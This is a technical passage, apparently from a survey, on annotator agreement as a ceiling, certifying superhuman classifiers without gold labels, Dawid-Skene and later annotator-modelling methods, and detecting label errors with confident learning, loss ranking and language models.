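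Agreement between annotators is an exact ceiling when they always agree on clear items and effectively toss a coin on the others. On the coin-toss items, a model will match an annotator only half the time, which is as often as two annotators match each other. A model can exceed annotator agreement only on items that annotators usually, but not always, label the same way.

### Certifying a better-than-human model without gold labels

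Comparing agreement figures can suggest that a model is more accurate than its annotators, but the arithmetic above assumed that errors were independent. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proposes a test with weaker assumptions. The test computes an upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy and a lower bound on the model's accuracy. If the model's lower bound is above the annotator's upper bound, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

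The annotators' maximum follows from the fact that two annotators agree at least whenever both are right. Assume that one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right. Then both are right at least as often as the product of their accuracies, so for equally accurate annotators a² ≤ A, and

a ≤ √A

With more than two annotators, A is the average agreement over all pairs. For the annotators who agree on 82% of items, the bound is 90.6%, just above their true accuracy of 90%. A more rigorous version allows for annotators of unequal skill by including each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves in the average, which gives a bound of 93.8% for three annotators.

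The test uses the model's agreement with the majority label as the minimum for the model's accuracy. Agreement could overstate accuracy if the model often repeats the majority's mistakes, so the test assumes that, where the majority is wrong, the model gives the correct label at least as often as any particular wrong one. In the running example, a perfect model matches the majority of three annotators on 97.2% of items and passes. It would match a single annotator on only 90% and fail, so the method needs several annotators per item.

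Xu and colleagues checked the method on 100 generated images of coloured shapes, where the correct answer could be found by counting the objects. Ten crowdworkers judged which colour was most common and, in a separate task, which shape was. Their answers were correct about 84% of the time for colour and 54% for shape. Both assumptions held, and the test needed labels from more than four annotators for colour and more than six for shape to certify a strong object-detection model.

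They then applied the test to published results on two language tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

| Task | Highest possible accuracy of the average annotator (approximate / strict) | Best model's agreement with combined human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, two classes | 93.9% / 96.0% | 97.1% |
| Sentiment, five classes | 66.0% / 79.0% | 59.1% |
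| Sentence inference, three classes | 87.9% / 90.4% | 91.9% |

The agreement rates come from a limited number of test items, so Xu and colleagues also calculated their confidence in each result. The chance that an estimate is too favourable by more than t is at most exp(−2Nt²), where N is the number of items. With the approximate bound, confidence was above 99.9% for sentence inference, which has 10,000 test items, but only 62% for two-class sentiment, which has 1,821. The five-class result doesn't show that the model is worse than people, because it gives only a minimum for the model's accuracy, and the true accuracy could be high even though that minimum is low.

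These confidence figures cover only sampling error and are worthless if the assumptions fail. In the version published in 2023, Xu and colleagues call the assumption about the model mild because even random guessing meets it. But a model trained on human labels can do worse than guessing on the items that people get wrong. Suppose annotators are always right on 80% of items and right only 40% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is 88%, they agree on 90.4% of items, and the approximate bound is about 95%. A model that learns the most common human label for each item would match the majority vote of a large group almost perfectly, so it would pass the test despite being right on only 80% of items.

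The experiment with coloured shapes could not reveal this problem because its detectors had learned from other generated images rather than from the crowdworkers' answers. The language models in the table, however, had learned from human labels. Xu and colleagues recommend checking the assumptions on a small set of gold labels where possible, which is probably the only safe way to use the method.

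### Recent comparisons with language models

In tests from 2026, some models clearly agreed with human annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other. Omar and colleagues replaced one of three human labels with a model's. On a set of restaurant reviews, the human labels had an alpha of 0.72, which rose to 0.79 with any of several models. Two of the three pairs of labels in the mixed group involve the model, so its alpha with a single person must have been roughly 0.82. But on a dataset about loneliness, even the best model lowered alpha from 0.90 to 0.61.

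*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports a similar result with experts. Three specialists agreed with one another on 92.6% of labels, and a language model with an optimised prompt agreed with them on 95.7%. By the formula above, people who agree on 92.6% of two-class items are each about 96% accurate, so a perfect labeller would agree with each of them about 96% of the time. We would therefore expect the model's figure if it were nearly perfect and the experts made random errors, but a model that had learned the experts' shared habits could also produce it.

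Models don't always reach the level of agreement between people. In *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026), models ranked arguments by political position and agreed with people much less than people agreed with one another. The paper calls human annotations a clear upper bound, but the combined human ranking scores a perfect 1.0 only because it is compared with itself.

Agreement tests also reward labellers for matching the majority. Calderon and colleagues proved that their measure, when applied to tasks with fixed categories, gives the highest possible score to a model that always chooses the annotators' majority label. A model that corrected the majority's mistakes would therefore score lower.

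Such tests show little when human agreement is very low. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), human readers judged what had become of past research questions in astronomy, and their kappa was only 0.17. Every model agreed with the expert slightly more than that, but the people agreed too little to provide a reliable standard for validating a model. Two leading models had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, which could mean that they had found the right answers or that they shared biases.

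Omar and colleagues measured the problem in simulations where they knew the correct labels. With 200 items, their test accepted 98% of models that were more accurate than the annotators and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. But when the annotators' alpha fell below 0.1, models that answered at random began to pass. The researchers recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that level.

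## Estimating which annotators to trust

When several people label the same item, a project can combine their labels into one better label before training a model. The simplest way is to count votes. Other methods estimate each annotator's reliability without gold labels and give more weight to the more reliable annotators.

### Majority vote

Suppose three annotators label items in a two-class task. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

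0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 ≈ 78.4%

With five annotators, at least three must be right:

0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 ≈ 83.7%

If annotators are each right 70% of the time and make errors independently, a majority vote among three is 8.4 percentage points more accurate than a single annotator. Going from three to five adds another 5.3 points, and eleven annotators would reach 92%. Voting helps only if annotators do better than chance. If each is right 40% of the time, a vote among three is right only 35% of the time.

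Votes among real annotators also remove some individual variation. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models' labels with those of human coders. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was on average 0.08 higher when the models were compared with the humans' majority vote instead of with individual coders.

A majority vote treats all annotators as equally good. Suppose Dana is right 95% of the time, and Eli and Finn 60% each. Their majority vote is right 81.6% of the time, so Dana's labels alone would be more accurate. But it is hard to tell that Dana is the good annotator when nobody knows the correct labels.

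### The Dawid-Skene method

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on this problem for patient records, where the true answer is often unavailable. They described each annotator by a confusion matrix, a table giving the probability of each label for each true class. A perfect annotator has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The method alternates between estimating the matrices and estimating the true labels:

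1. Take the majority vote as a provisional answer for each item.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with the provisional answers to estimate that annotator's matrix. Estimate how common each class is in the same way.
3. Use the matrices to calculate the probability of each class for each item.
4. Return to step 2 with these probabilities as the provisional answers, so that an item with a 70% chance of being toxic counts as 0.7 of a toxic item. Stop when the estimates settle.

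In step 3, if annotators 1 to M give an item the labels l₁ to l_M, then

P(class k | labels) ∝ d_k × A₁(l₁, k) × … × A_M(l_M, k)

where d_k is the share of items in class k and A_m(l, k) is the probability that annotator m gives label l to an item of class k. Multiplying these probabilities assumes that annotators err independently once the true class is fixed.

A full confusion matrix gives more information than a single accuracy figure. Suppose a moderator catches only half of all toxic comments but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. This moderator's "toxic" label multiplies the odds that a comment is toxic by 0.50/0.01 = 50, while a "harmless" label only about halves them.

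### How one annotator comes to outvote two

Suppose Dana, Eli and Finn label 100 comments, half of them toxic, and each is equally accurate on both classes. One number per annotator is then enough. With the accuracies above, the expected pattern is:

| Labels | Comments | Dana is right on |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 35 | 34.2 |
| Dana disagrees with both others | 17 | 15.2 |
| Eli disagrees with both others | 24 | 22.8 |
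| Finn disagrees with both others | 24 | 22.8 |

The method sees only the first two columns. Dana matches the majority on 83 comments, and Eli and Finn on 76 each, so the first accuracy estimates are 83%, 76% and 76%. When Dana disagrees with both others, the odds that Dana is right are

(0.83/0.17) / (0.76/0.24)² ≈ 0.49

which is a probability of 33%. Eli and Finn still win, but Dana now gets partial credit for these 17 comments. Repeating step 2 lowers the estimates to 80% for Dana and 70% for the others, which widens Dana's lead. Over the next passes the probability that Dana is right rises to 43%, 47% and 49.9%, and on the fifth pass it reaches 52%. From then on, Dana outvotes the other two.

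The algorithm, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", eventually settles on estimates of 95% and 60% and a probability of 89%. The combined labels are now the same as Dana's, so their accuracy has risen from 81.6% to 95%.

With two equally common classes, the final weight of an annotator's vote is ln(a/(1 − a)), where a is the annotator's accuracy. The weight is 2.94 for Dana and 0.41 for each of the others, so outvoting Dana would take eight annotators like Eli.

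The agreement rates contain the information that makes this possible. Dana agrees with Eli on 59 comments and with Finn on 59, while Eli and Finn agree with each other on only 52. For two annotators with accuracies a and b and independent errors, the agreement rate A satisfies

2A − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Three annotators give three such equations, enough to solve for three accuracies, whereas two annotators give only one.

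### When the method cannot identify the truth

Even with three annotators, the equations have a second solution. If every true label were reversed, and Dana were right 5% of the time and the others 40%, the observed labels would look exactly the same. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016) describes the usual remedy, which is to assume that annotators are right more than half the time on average. If most of them misunderstand the task, this assumption selects the wrong solution.

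*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) gives the general conditions for more than two classes. At least three annotators must label enough of the same items, and their confusion matrices must be invertible. An annotator who uses labels in the same proportions for cats and dogs fails the second condition, because those labels can't help tell the two apart. Even when a unique best solution exists, the algorithm can settle on a worse one if it starts from poor estimates.

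Errors that annotators share are a more serious problem. Suppose Finn copies Eli's labels. The two now agree on everything, so the method estimates that both are perfect and that Dana, who agrees with them on 59 comments, is right 59% of the time. The combined labels are then the same as Eli's, which are 60% accurate. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a milder version of this with language models as the annotators. Their errors were so strongly correlated that Dawid-Skene labels were less accurate than a majority vote on a sentence-inference task (70.7% compared with 72.0%). Across three other datasets, the largest improvement over a majority vote was from 88.7% to 89.5%.

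The method also needs many labels from each annotator. With ten classes, each matrix has 90 separate probabilities to estimate, but many crowdworkers label only a few dozen items. *Understanding the Essence* (2025) instead estimates a small set of typical matrices and describes each annotator as a mixture of them. A simpler option is to estimate only one accuracy per annotator.

Dawid and Skene's model does not account for item difficulty, so it treats a blurred photograph like a sharp one. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds terms for how hard each item is, how well it separates good annotators from bad ones, and how easily its label can be guessed.

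Ibrahim and colleagues report that the original method clearly beat voting on three sets of real crowd labels. The table gives the share of combined labels that did not match the gold labels.

| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (text retrieval) | 19,033 | 762 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Bluebird | 108 | 39 | 21.3% | 12.0% |
| RTE (sentence inference) | 800 | 164 | 10.3% | 7.3% |

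Other ways of estimating reliability did much worse than voting on some of the same data, so a bad estimate of whom to trust can be worse than trusting everyone equally. One method, which passes messages between items and annotators, had an error rate of 11.1% on Bluebird but 39.8% on RTE.

### Rating annotators while training the classifier

Dawid and Skene's method uses only the labels and ignores the items themselves. If a classifier is learning from the same data, its predictions provide further evidence about the correct labels. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, added this evidence by replacing the overall class frequency d_k with the classifier's predicted probability for each item. Each pass also retrains the classifier on the updated label probabilities. In their experiments, this joint training gave better labels and a better classifier than estimating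 the labels first and training the classifier afterwards.

In *Learning From Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) use a classifier to rate annotators even when each item has only one label. The original method fails here because an item's only label is also its majority vote, so every annotator appears perfect. Khetan and colleagues first train the classifier on the raw labels, then build each annotator's confusion matrix by comparing the annotator's labels with the classifier's predictions. They use the matrices to calculate the probability of each class for each item, and retrain with these probabilities as weights. Two rounds were enough in their experiments.

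The classifier doesn't have to be very accurate for this to work. If it is right on 80% of items in a ten-class task, a perfect annotator will agree with it on 80% of items and one who clicks at random will agree on about 10%, so a hundred labels from each person are plenty to tell them apart. But if the classifier has memorised its training labels, it agrees with every annotator, and its agreement can't be used to tell good annotators from bad ones.

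This changes how a project should spend its labelling budget. Khetan and colleagues simulated annotators for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a fixed budget of 1.2 million labels. One label on each of 1.2 million images produced a better classifier than nine labels on each of about 133,000. In their theory, labelling each item once is best when annotators are right at least 82.5% of the time, and in the experiments it was best at much lower accuracies too. Single labelling has this advantage only if unlabelled items cost almost nothing, as web photographs do but biopsies do not.

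The gains were smaller with real annotators. Khetan and colleagues used the raw crowd labels for MS-COCO, a set of photographs that annotators labelled with which of 80 kinds of object were present. With about nine annotators per image, the classifier's F1 score against the final MS-COCO labels was 0.433 after majority voting, 0.447 after Dawid-Skene and 0.451 with their method. Training on the final labels themselves gave 0.512, so most of the loss in F1 from noisy labels remained.

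### Separating annotators' errors from the classifier's

In *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019) train the classifier and the annotators' confusion matrices together instead of alternating between them. The classifier outputs a probability for each true class. Multiplying these probabilities by an annotator's confusion matrix gives the probability that the annotator will choose each label. Training adjusts the classifier and the matrices so that these predictions match the labels the annotators actually gave.

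Many combinations of classifier and matrices fit the labels equally well. Suppose an annotator labels clear photographs of cats "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30% of the time. The classifier could give "cat" a probability of 100%, with a matrix in which the annotator is 70% accurate, or it could give "cat" a probability of 70%, with a matrix in which the annotator is always right.

Tanno and colleagues favour the first explanation by adding a penalty proportional to the trace of each matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries). The penalty pushes the annotators' estimated reliability as low as the data allow. They proved that the smallest trace gives the true matrices if the model fits the annotators' label distributions exactly. The proof also requires that, averaged over annotators, each label is used correctly more often than it is mistakenly used for any other single class. Accuracy fell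 steeply when simulated annotators broke this condition.

In one test, four simulated annotators labelled CIFAR-10 and were right 45% of the time on average. One of them systematically used the wrong class names. In another test, annotators sorted heart ultrasound images into six views. Six less experienced sonographers and two non-experts supplied the training labels. The gold labels covered only images on which the three most experienced sonographers agreed.

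| Training method | CIFAR-10, one simulated label per image | Heart ultrasound |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 36.0% | 71.0% |
| One confusion matrix shared by all annotators | 59.9% | 74.4% |
| Khetan and colleagues | 56.0% | 73.9% |
| Tanno and colleagues, without the penalty | 76.3% | 71.0% |
| Tanno and colleagues, with the penalty | 77.7% | 75.6% |

In the simulation, modelling annotators separately raised scores by almost 18 points over a single shared matrix. On the ultrasound images the gain was only about one point, probably because real sonographers differ less from one another than the simulated annotators did. The ultrasound scores may also overstate how well every method performs, since images on which three experts agree are likely to be easier than average.

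### A network with one output per doctor

Guan and colleagues took a different approach with retinal photographs. Ophthalmologists use these to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, on a five-point scale from none to most severe. Two doctors gave the same image the same grade only 55.4% of the time. A doctor who graded an image again later gave it the same grade 70.7% of the time. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from individual doctors grading inconsistently, but doctors also differ from one another.

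The training set had 126,522 images and grades from 54 doctors, most of whom had seen only a small part of it. The baseline network learned to predict the average of the grades each image had received. Guan and colleagues then built a network with shared image-processing layers and 31 separate outputs, one for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 images and one for all the others combined. Training on an image adjusted only the outputs for the doctors who had graded it. For a new image, the network averaged the predictions from all 31 outputs.

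They then froze the network and learned a weight for each doctor's output. For each training image, they combined the outputs for the doctors who had not graded it and adjusted the weights so that the result matched the grades from those who had. This gives more weight to accurate outputs, and also to those whose errors differ from the rest, because those errors cancel in the average.

Three retina specialists graded the 3,547 test images and discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. None of their grades were in the training data. Each figure below is an average over ten training runs.

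| What the network learned from | Five-class error |
|---|---|
| The average grade for each image | 23.83% |
| Labels re-estimated by an older algorithm | 23.74% |
| Each doctor's grades, with outputs averaged equally | 21.86% |
| Each doctor's grades, with a learned weight per doctor | 20.58% |
| Each doctor's grades, with weights that vary by image | 20.63% |

The older algorithm, which Welinder and Perona published in 2010, belongs to the same family as Dawid-Skene. It estimates how reliable each doctor is and corrects the labels before the network trains on them. It barely helped, while the full doctor-by-doctor network made about a seventh fewer errors than the baseline. This comparison is between networks, so it doesn't show that the best one grades more accurately than an ophthalmologist.

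Guan and colleagues' explanation is that a training example constrains a network more when its target answer contains more information. "Dr Lee said moderate and Dr Shah said mild" contains more than the average of the two grades. For example, if Dr Lee is consistently stricter than Dr Shah, two almost identical images will get different average grades when Dr Lee grades one and Dr Shah the other. A network that predicts the average has no information about who graded each image, so it can't distinguish this difference from random noise. With separate outputs, the network can learn Dr Lee's strictness in Dr Lee's output, and the shared layers can learn features of the retina. Averaging all 31 predictions then gives every new image the same simulated panel, whereas each training image had a different handful of graders.

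The averaged outputs still predict what doctors would say, which may differ from the truth. In Tanno and colleagues' ultrasound test, the doctor-by-doctor network scored only 59.2%, well below an ordinary network. This may be partly because two of the annotators were non-experts. Researchers also don't always get the best results from a method that competes with their own.

### Comparisons on newer data

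In *dopanim*, Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2024) tested many of these methods on photographs of 15 easily confused animals. Twenty annotators labelled about 10,500 training images, with about five labels per image. The gold labels came from iNaturalist, a site where several users check each identification. Individual labels were right 67% of the time, and the majority vote was right 80.7% of the time. Every classifier used features from DINOv2, the pretrained image model that Zhu and colleagues also used.

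Ordinary training on the majority labels gave 80.3% accuracy on test images, and training on the gold labels gave 89.0%. The two best methods for modelling annotators reached 84.2%, which was more accurate than the majority labels themselves. Tanno and colleagues' method scored 81.6%. The crowd layer, an older method that learns a matrix for each annotator without that method's penalty, scored 75.2%, worse than ordinary training on the majority labels. With one randomly chosen label per image, one of the annotator-modelling methods reached 79.3%, almost matching ordinary training on five times as many labels.

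Herde and colleagues also looked for signs of a good annotator that don't require gold labels for the images. Annotators who did well on a wildlife quiz, or who gave the same answer when they saw an image twice, tended to be more accurate. But adding such information to one of the two best methods changed its accuracy by less than half a point in most tests. Weighting votes by how confident annotators said they were helped more when labels were poor. It raised the accuracy of ordinary training by 9 points on the set with the worst labels and by 0.8 points on the full set.

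Letting an annotator's estimated reliability vary with the item has not consistently helped, even though a doctor may be good at spotting one kind of lesion and poor at another. Guan and colleagues gained nothing from weights that varied by image, and in Herde and colleagues' tests, methods that let reliability vary by item were no more reliable than those with one fixed matrix per annotator. *Meta-learning Representations for Learning from Multiple Annotators* (2025) found that fixed matrices worked better when data were scarce, probably because the more flexible ones have too many parameters to estimate from so little data.

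## Filtering out or correcting unreliable labels

Researchers can also discard or replace labels they don't trust, whereas weighting annotators by their reliability keeps every item in the dataset. They can find these labels by looking for items that annotators disagree on, or for labels that contradict a trained model's predictions.

### Keeping only unanimous labels

Suppose three annotators label items in a two-class task. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of items and all three are wrong on 0.2³ = 0.8%, so they are unanimous on 52%. Of the unanimous labels, 0.512/0.52 ≈ 98.5% are correct.

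| Labels used | Items kept out of 1,000 | Wrong labels | Accuracy of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 1,000 | 200 | 80% |
| Majority of three | 1,000 | 104 | 89.6% |
| Unanimous only | 520 | 8 | 98.5% |

The filter discards 480 items that majority voting would keep. The majority label is correct on 384 of them (80%) and wrong on 96. A model can average away random errors at that rate, and by the earlier formula for two classes, the 480 labels are worth roughly 170 clean ones.

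Real items also differ in difficulty. Suppose annotators are right 95% of the time on half of the items and 65% on the other half, which still averages 80%. They are now unanimous on 59% of items, but only 96% of the unanimous labels are correct. Hard items fall from half of the original data to 27% of what the filter keeps, and about one in seven of those kept has the wrong label. A model tested only on the kept items will therefore look more accurate than it would on the full collection.

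### Agreement by chance

Keeping only the items annotators agree on still leaves some labels that match by luck. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) estimates how many, using a model in which annotators always agree on easy items and toss coins independently on hard ones. Suppose two annotators label 1,000 items, with two equally common classes, and agree on 900. Two coin tosses match half the time, so the 100 disagreements suggest about 200 hard items, 100 of which are among the 900 agreed ones. That is 11% of the agreed items, with an upper limit of about 14% at 95% confidence, even though kappa is 0.8, which most projects would consider high.

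Requiring more annotators to agree quickly reduces the share of hard items in the agreed set. The chance that all the coin tosses match is 1/2 with two annotators, 1/4 with three and 1/16 with five. If 200 of 1,000 items are hard, hard items would make up 11%, 6% and 1.5% of the agreed set. In another example from Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, five annotators are unanimous on 660 of 1,000 items and have a kappa of about 0.64, below the usual threshold of 0.67. Even so, at least 95% of the unanimous items are easy, with 95% confidence. For two annotators to reach the same result, they could disagree on at most 33 items.

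The coin-toss labels add chance to every test comparison between models. On the 900 agreed items, two equally good models could differ by up to 35 correct answers (3.9% of the test set) by chance, although this bound is deliberately cautious.

Arbitrary labels on hard items can also do harm in training. Hard items tend to have features in common, so their arbitrary labels cluster and can teach a model a false pattern that it then applies to easy items. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman cite their own proof that a popular learning algorithm, the voted perceptron, can be affected by this no matter how much data it is trained on. This is an argument for filtering the training data, but the annotation model behind it doesn't include errors that annotators share. If every annotator misreads a guideline in the same way, the affected items look easy and pass the filter.

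### Performance on the discarded items

In *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?*, Hollink, Bilgin and van Ossenbruggen (2020) tested a model on the items that an agreement filter removes. The model was meant to predict which concepts are at the "basic level", where people name things most readily, such as "apple" as opposed to "fruit" or "Granny Smith". Two annotators labelled 518 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific, and agreed on 453 of them.

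In cross-validation on the agreed concepts, the classifier had a median accuracy of 0.84, averaged over the two classes, and a kappa of 0.66. When the researchers trained it on the agreed concepts and tested it on the 65 disputed ones, accuracy fell to 0.62 and kappa to 0.12. Those figures treat the first annotator's labels as correct, and the scores against the second annotator's labels were lower.

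No model could have done well against both annotators, because they gave opposite labels to all 65 concepts. The low score therefore doesn't prove that filtering damaged the classifier, but it does mean that the 0.84 may not hold for a collection that includes disputed concepts. Filtering didn't clearly help either, since classifiers trained and tested on one annotator's complete labels scored only slightly lower, and the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the disputes may have no right answer. For example, one annotator put "berry" at the basic level, and the other chose "strawberry" and "blackberry".

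### Confident learning

Most datasets have only one label per item, so there is no agreement to check. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, look for errors by comparing each label with a model's prediction:

1. **Predict each item with a model that has not seen its label.** Split the data into four parts, train on three and predict the fourth, then rotate. This prevents the model from simply memorising a wrong label.
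2. **Set a threshold for each class.** The threshold for "toxic" is the average probability of "toxic" that the model gives to comments labelled toxic.
3. **Count the probable errors.** For each item, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold, and take the most probable of them as the likely true class. Enter the item in a table with the given labels as rows and the likely true classes as columns. Leave out items that reach no threshold.
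4. **Rescale the table.** Make each row add up to the number of items with that label. Dividing by the size of the dataset then gives an estimate of how often each combination of given label and true class occurs.
5. **Remove the probable errors and retrain,** giving more weight to classes that lost more items.

The thresholds matter when a model is more confident about some classes than others. Suppose toxic comments are rare, and the thresholds are 0.40 for "toxic" and 0.95 for "harmless". A comment labelled harmless gets a 45% probability of being toxic. The model's top prediction agrees with the label, but confident learning still counts the comment as a probable error because 45% is above the threshold for "toxic". Another comment, labelled toxic, gets a 70% probability of being harmless. A simple check for disagreement would flag it, but confident learning leaves it out of the count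 because 70% is below the threshold for "harmless". If the method counts 60 of 100 comments labelled toxic as toxic and 20 as harmless, and leaves out the other 20, it rescales the counts to 75 and 25 and so estimates 25 errors.

Northcutt and colleagues changed 40% of CIFAR-10's training labels and used their method to flag the wrong ones. It caught 91% of the wrong labels, and 78% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Ordinary training on all the images gave 60% accuracy on the test set, whose labels were unchanged, and training without the flagged images gave 87%. But the artificial errors depended only on the true class, as the method assumes. On ImageNet's real labels, people checked 500 flagged images and found a problem with 58%. These problems included images that showed several objects and classes that overlapped, such as "tub" and "bathtub".

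### How many real errors it finds

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) applied the same method to ten widely used test sets. Five crowdworkers then checked each flagged item, or each item in a sample where too many were flagged. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five thought it fitted the item. On average across the datasets, 51% of flagged labels were errors, and these made up at least 3.3% of all labels. The share ranged from 0.15% in the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10% in a collection of quick sketches.

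The 3.3% is a minimum because crowdworkers saw only flagged items. For ImageNet, experts also reviewed a sample of images that the method had not flagged. They found label errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of images were unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues put ImageNet's true error rate at nearly 20%, up from their original estimate of 6%. By these figures, confident learning had flagged only about a quarter of the errors.

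The share of flagged items confirmed as errors also depends on who checks them. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) noticed that some crowdworkers spent implausibly little time on this kind of task, and repeated two of the checks with stricter controls. The share fell from 55% to 41% for film reviews and from 73% to 51% for Amazon reviews.

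One reason the method can miss so many errors may be that models learn to reproduce wrong labels, which then don't look suspicious. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all 400,000 labels in a collection of scanned documents and found about 10.5% of them wrong, including 31% of the documents labelled as letters. Yet the best published model matches 98.8% of the test labels. If about a tenth of those labels are wrong, the model must be reproducing most of the errors. Duplicates probably make this worse, because about 35% of the test documents have a near-copy in the training set. If both copies carry the same wrong label, a prediction learned from one will match the other's label.

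Detection works much better when the errors are scattered. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested confident learning on artificial errors and on human ones, including the deliberately bad set of CIFAR-10 crowd labels. Confident learning scored a randomly chosen wrong label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one 97 to 99.8% of the time. A newer method that needs only the final trained model did almost as well, with 96 to 99.5%.

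### Ranking labels by loss

In a simpler approach, Chong and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained language model on the task and ranked held-out items by the model's loss, so that people could check the items with the highest losses first. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the item's label. A label with a probability of 90% has a loss of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 1% has a loss of about 4.6.

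The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of real errors among the items checked so far, averaged over the whole search. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the dataset's error rate. The researchers treated real human labels as wrong when they differed from the final or expert ones.

| Dataset | Simple classifier with confident learning | Loss of one pretrained model | Loss of three pretrained models combined | Three pretrained models with confident learning |
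|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference, 5% wrong | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Parts of speech in tweets, 5% wrong | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Parts of speech in tweets, crowd majority labels, 20% wrong | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The first column uses a much weaker classifier, which makes ranking by loss look far better than confident learning. Adding confident learning to the pretrained models changed almost nothing. The gain therefore comes from the pretrained model's knowledge of language, and hardly depends on which of the two methods is used to apply its predictions.

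The two sets of tweet labels contain different kinds of error. In the first, the wrong labels come from individual dissenting annotators. In the second, they are majority votes that differ from the expert label, so several annotators usually made the same mistake. The ranking scores 0.68 on the first set, where a random order would score 0.05, and only 0.48 on the second, where a random order would score 0.20.

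Correcting the labels ranked as most suspicious also worked much better on the individual errors than on the majority's, because a model that has learned the annotators' shared mistakes is little help in finding them. With 5% individual errors in the test labels, a model that was actually 93% accurate appeared to be 89% accurate, and correction removed almost all of the gap. With the majority's errors, a model appeared to be 89.3% accurate but matched only 82.0% of the expert labels, and after correction it still appeared to be 88.5% accurate.

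### Large language models as error detectors

A language model can't have learned a dataset's particular errors unless it was trained on that dataset's labels, whether in pretraining or later. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) combined four language models and four prompts to check whether one text was factually consistent with another, using 160 examples from each of four datasets. Two of the researchers then judged every example where the combined prediction differed from the original label, without seeing the prediction or the label.

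| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| Fact checking | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

In three of the four datasets, the original label was right in most of the cases where the models disagreed with it, so disagreement alone is a poor reason to change a label. When the models' combined confidence was above 95%, however, more than two thirds of the contradicted labels were human errors. The error rates in the table are probably too low, because the researchers accepted every label that the models agreed with and so missed any errors that the models and the annotators shared.

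Two papers from 2026 look for errors in benchmarks used to test language models. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, uses a statistical method from exam design that jointly estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. Applied to many models, the method flags questions that otherwise strong models tend to get "wrong". Of the flagged questions, 81% had a wrong or subjective answer, compared with 3% of the others. One reward model agreed with 78% of the benchmark's wrong answers, compared with 38% for its peers, which may mean that the benchmark had leaked into its training data.

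*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) examines two datasets for translating English sentences into formal logic, and uses a language model to direct human checkers to the most likely errors. About 42% of the examples it examined contained annotation errors. Language models scored 11 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected labels, so much of their apparent error rate came from mistakes in the original labels.

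### Learning corrections from a small clean set

A project with gold labels for a small part of its data can train a model to correct the rest. In *Learning From Noisy Large-Scale Datasets With Minimal Supervision*, Veit, Alldrin and colleagues (2017) had 9 million images labelled by an image classifier, and about 27% of those labels were wrong. They also had about 40,000 images whose classifier labels people had verified. Each image could have several labels from a set of 6,012.

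Their network has two parts that share the same image features. The first part, the cleaning network, takes the image and all its noisy labels and learns from the verified images what to add or subtract. If y is the list of noisy labels, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, the cleaned list is

ĉ = y + g(y, image), limited to values between 0 and 1

where g is the learned correction. Until the network learns otherwise, g is close to zero and the labels stay as they are. Seeing all the labels together helps because errors follow patterns. For example, many sports photographs carried the labels "ball game" and "team sport" whatever the sport. The second part is an ordinary image classifier, which learns from the cleaned labels and, where they exist, the verified ones.

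| Training | Average precision, every label counted equally | Average precision, every class counted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels only | 83.8 | 61.8 |
| Then verified labels only | 85.9 | 61.5 |
| Then verified and noisy labels mixed | 84.8 | 61.9 |
| Then verified and cleaned labels | 87.7 | 62.4 |

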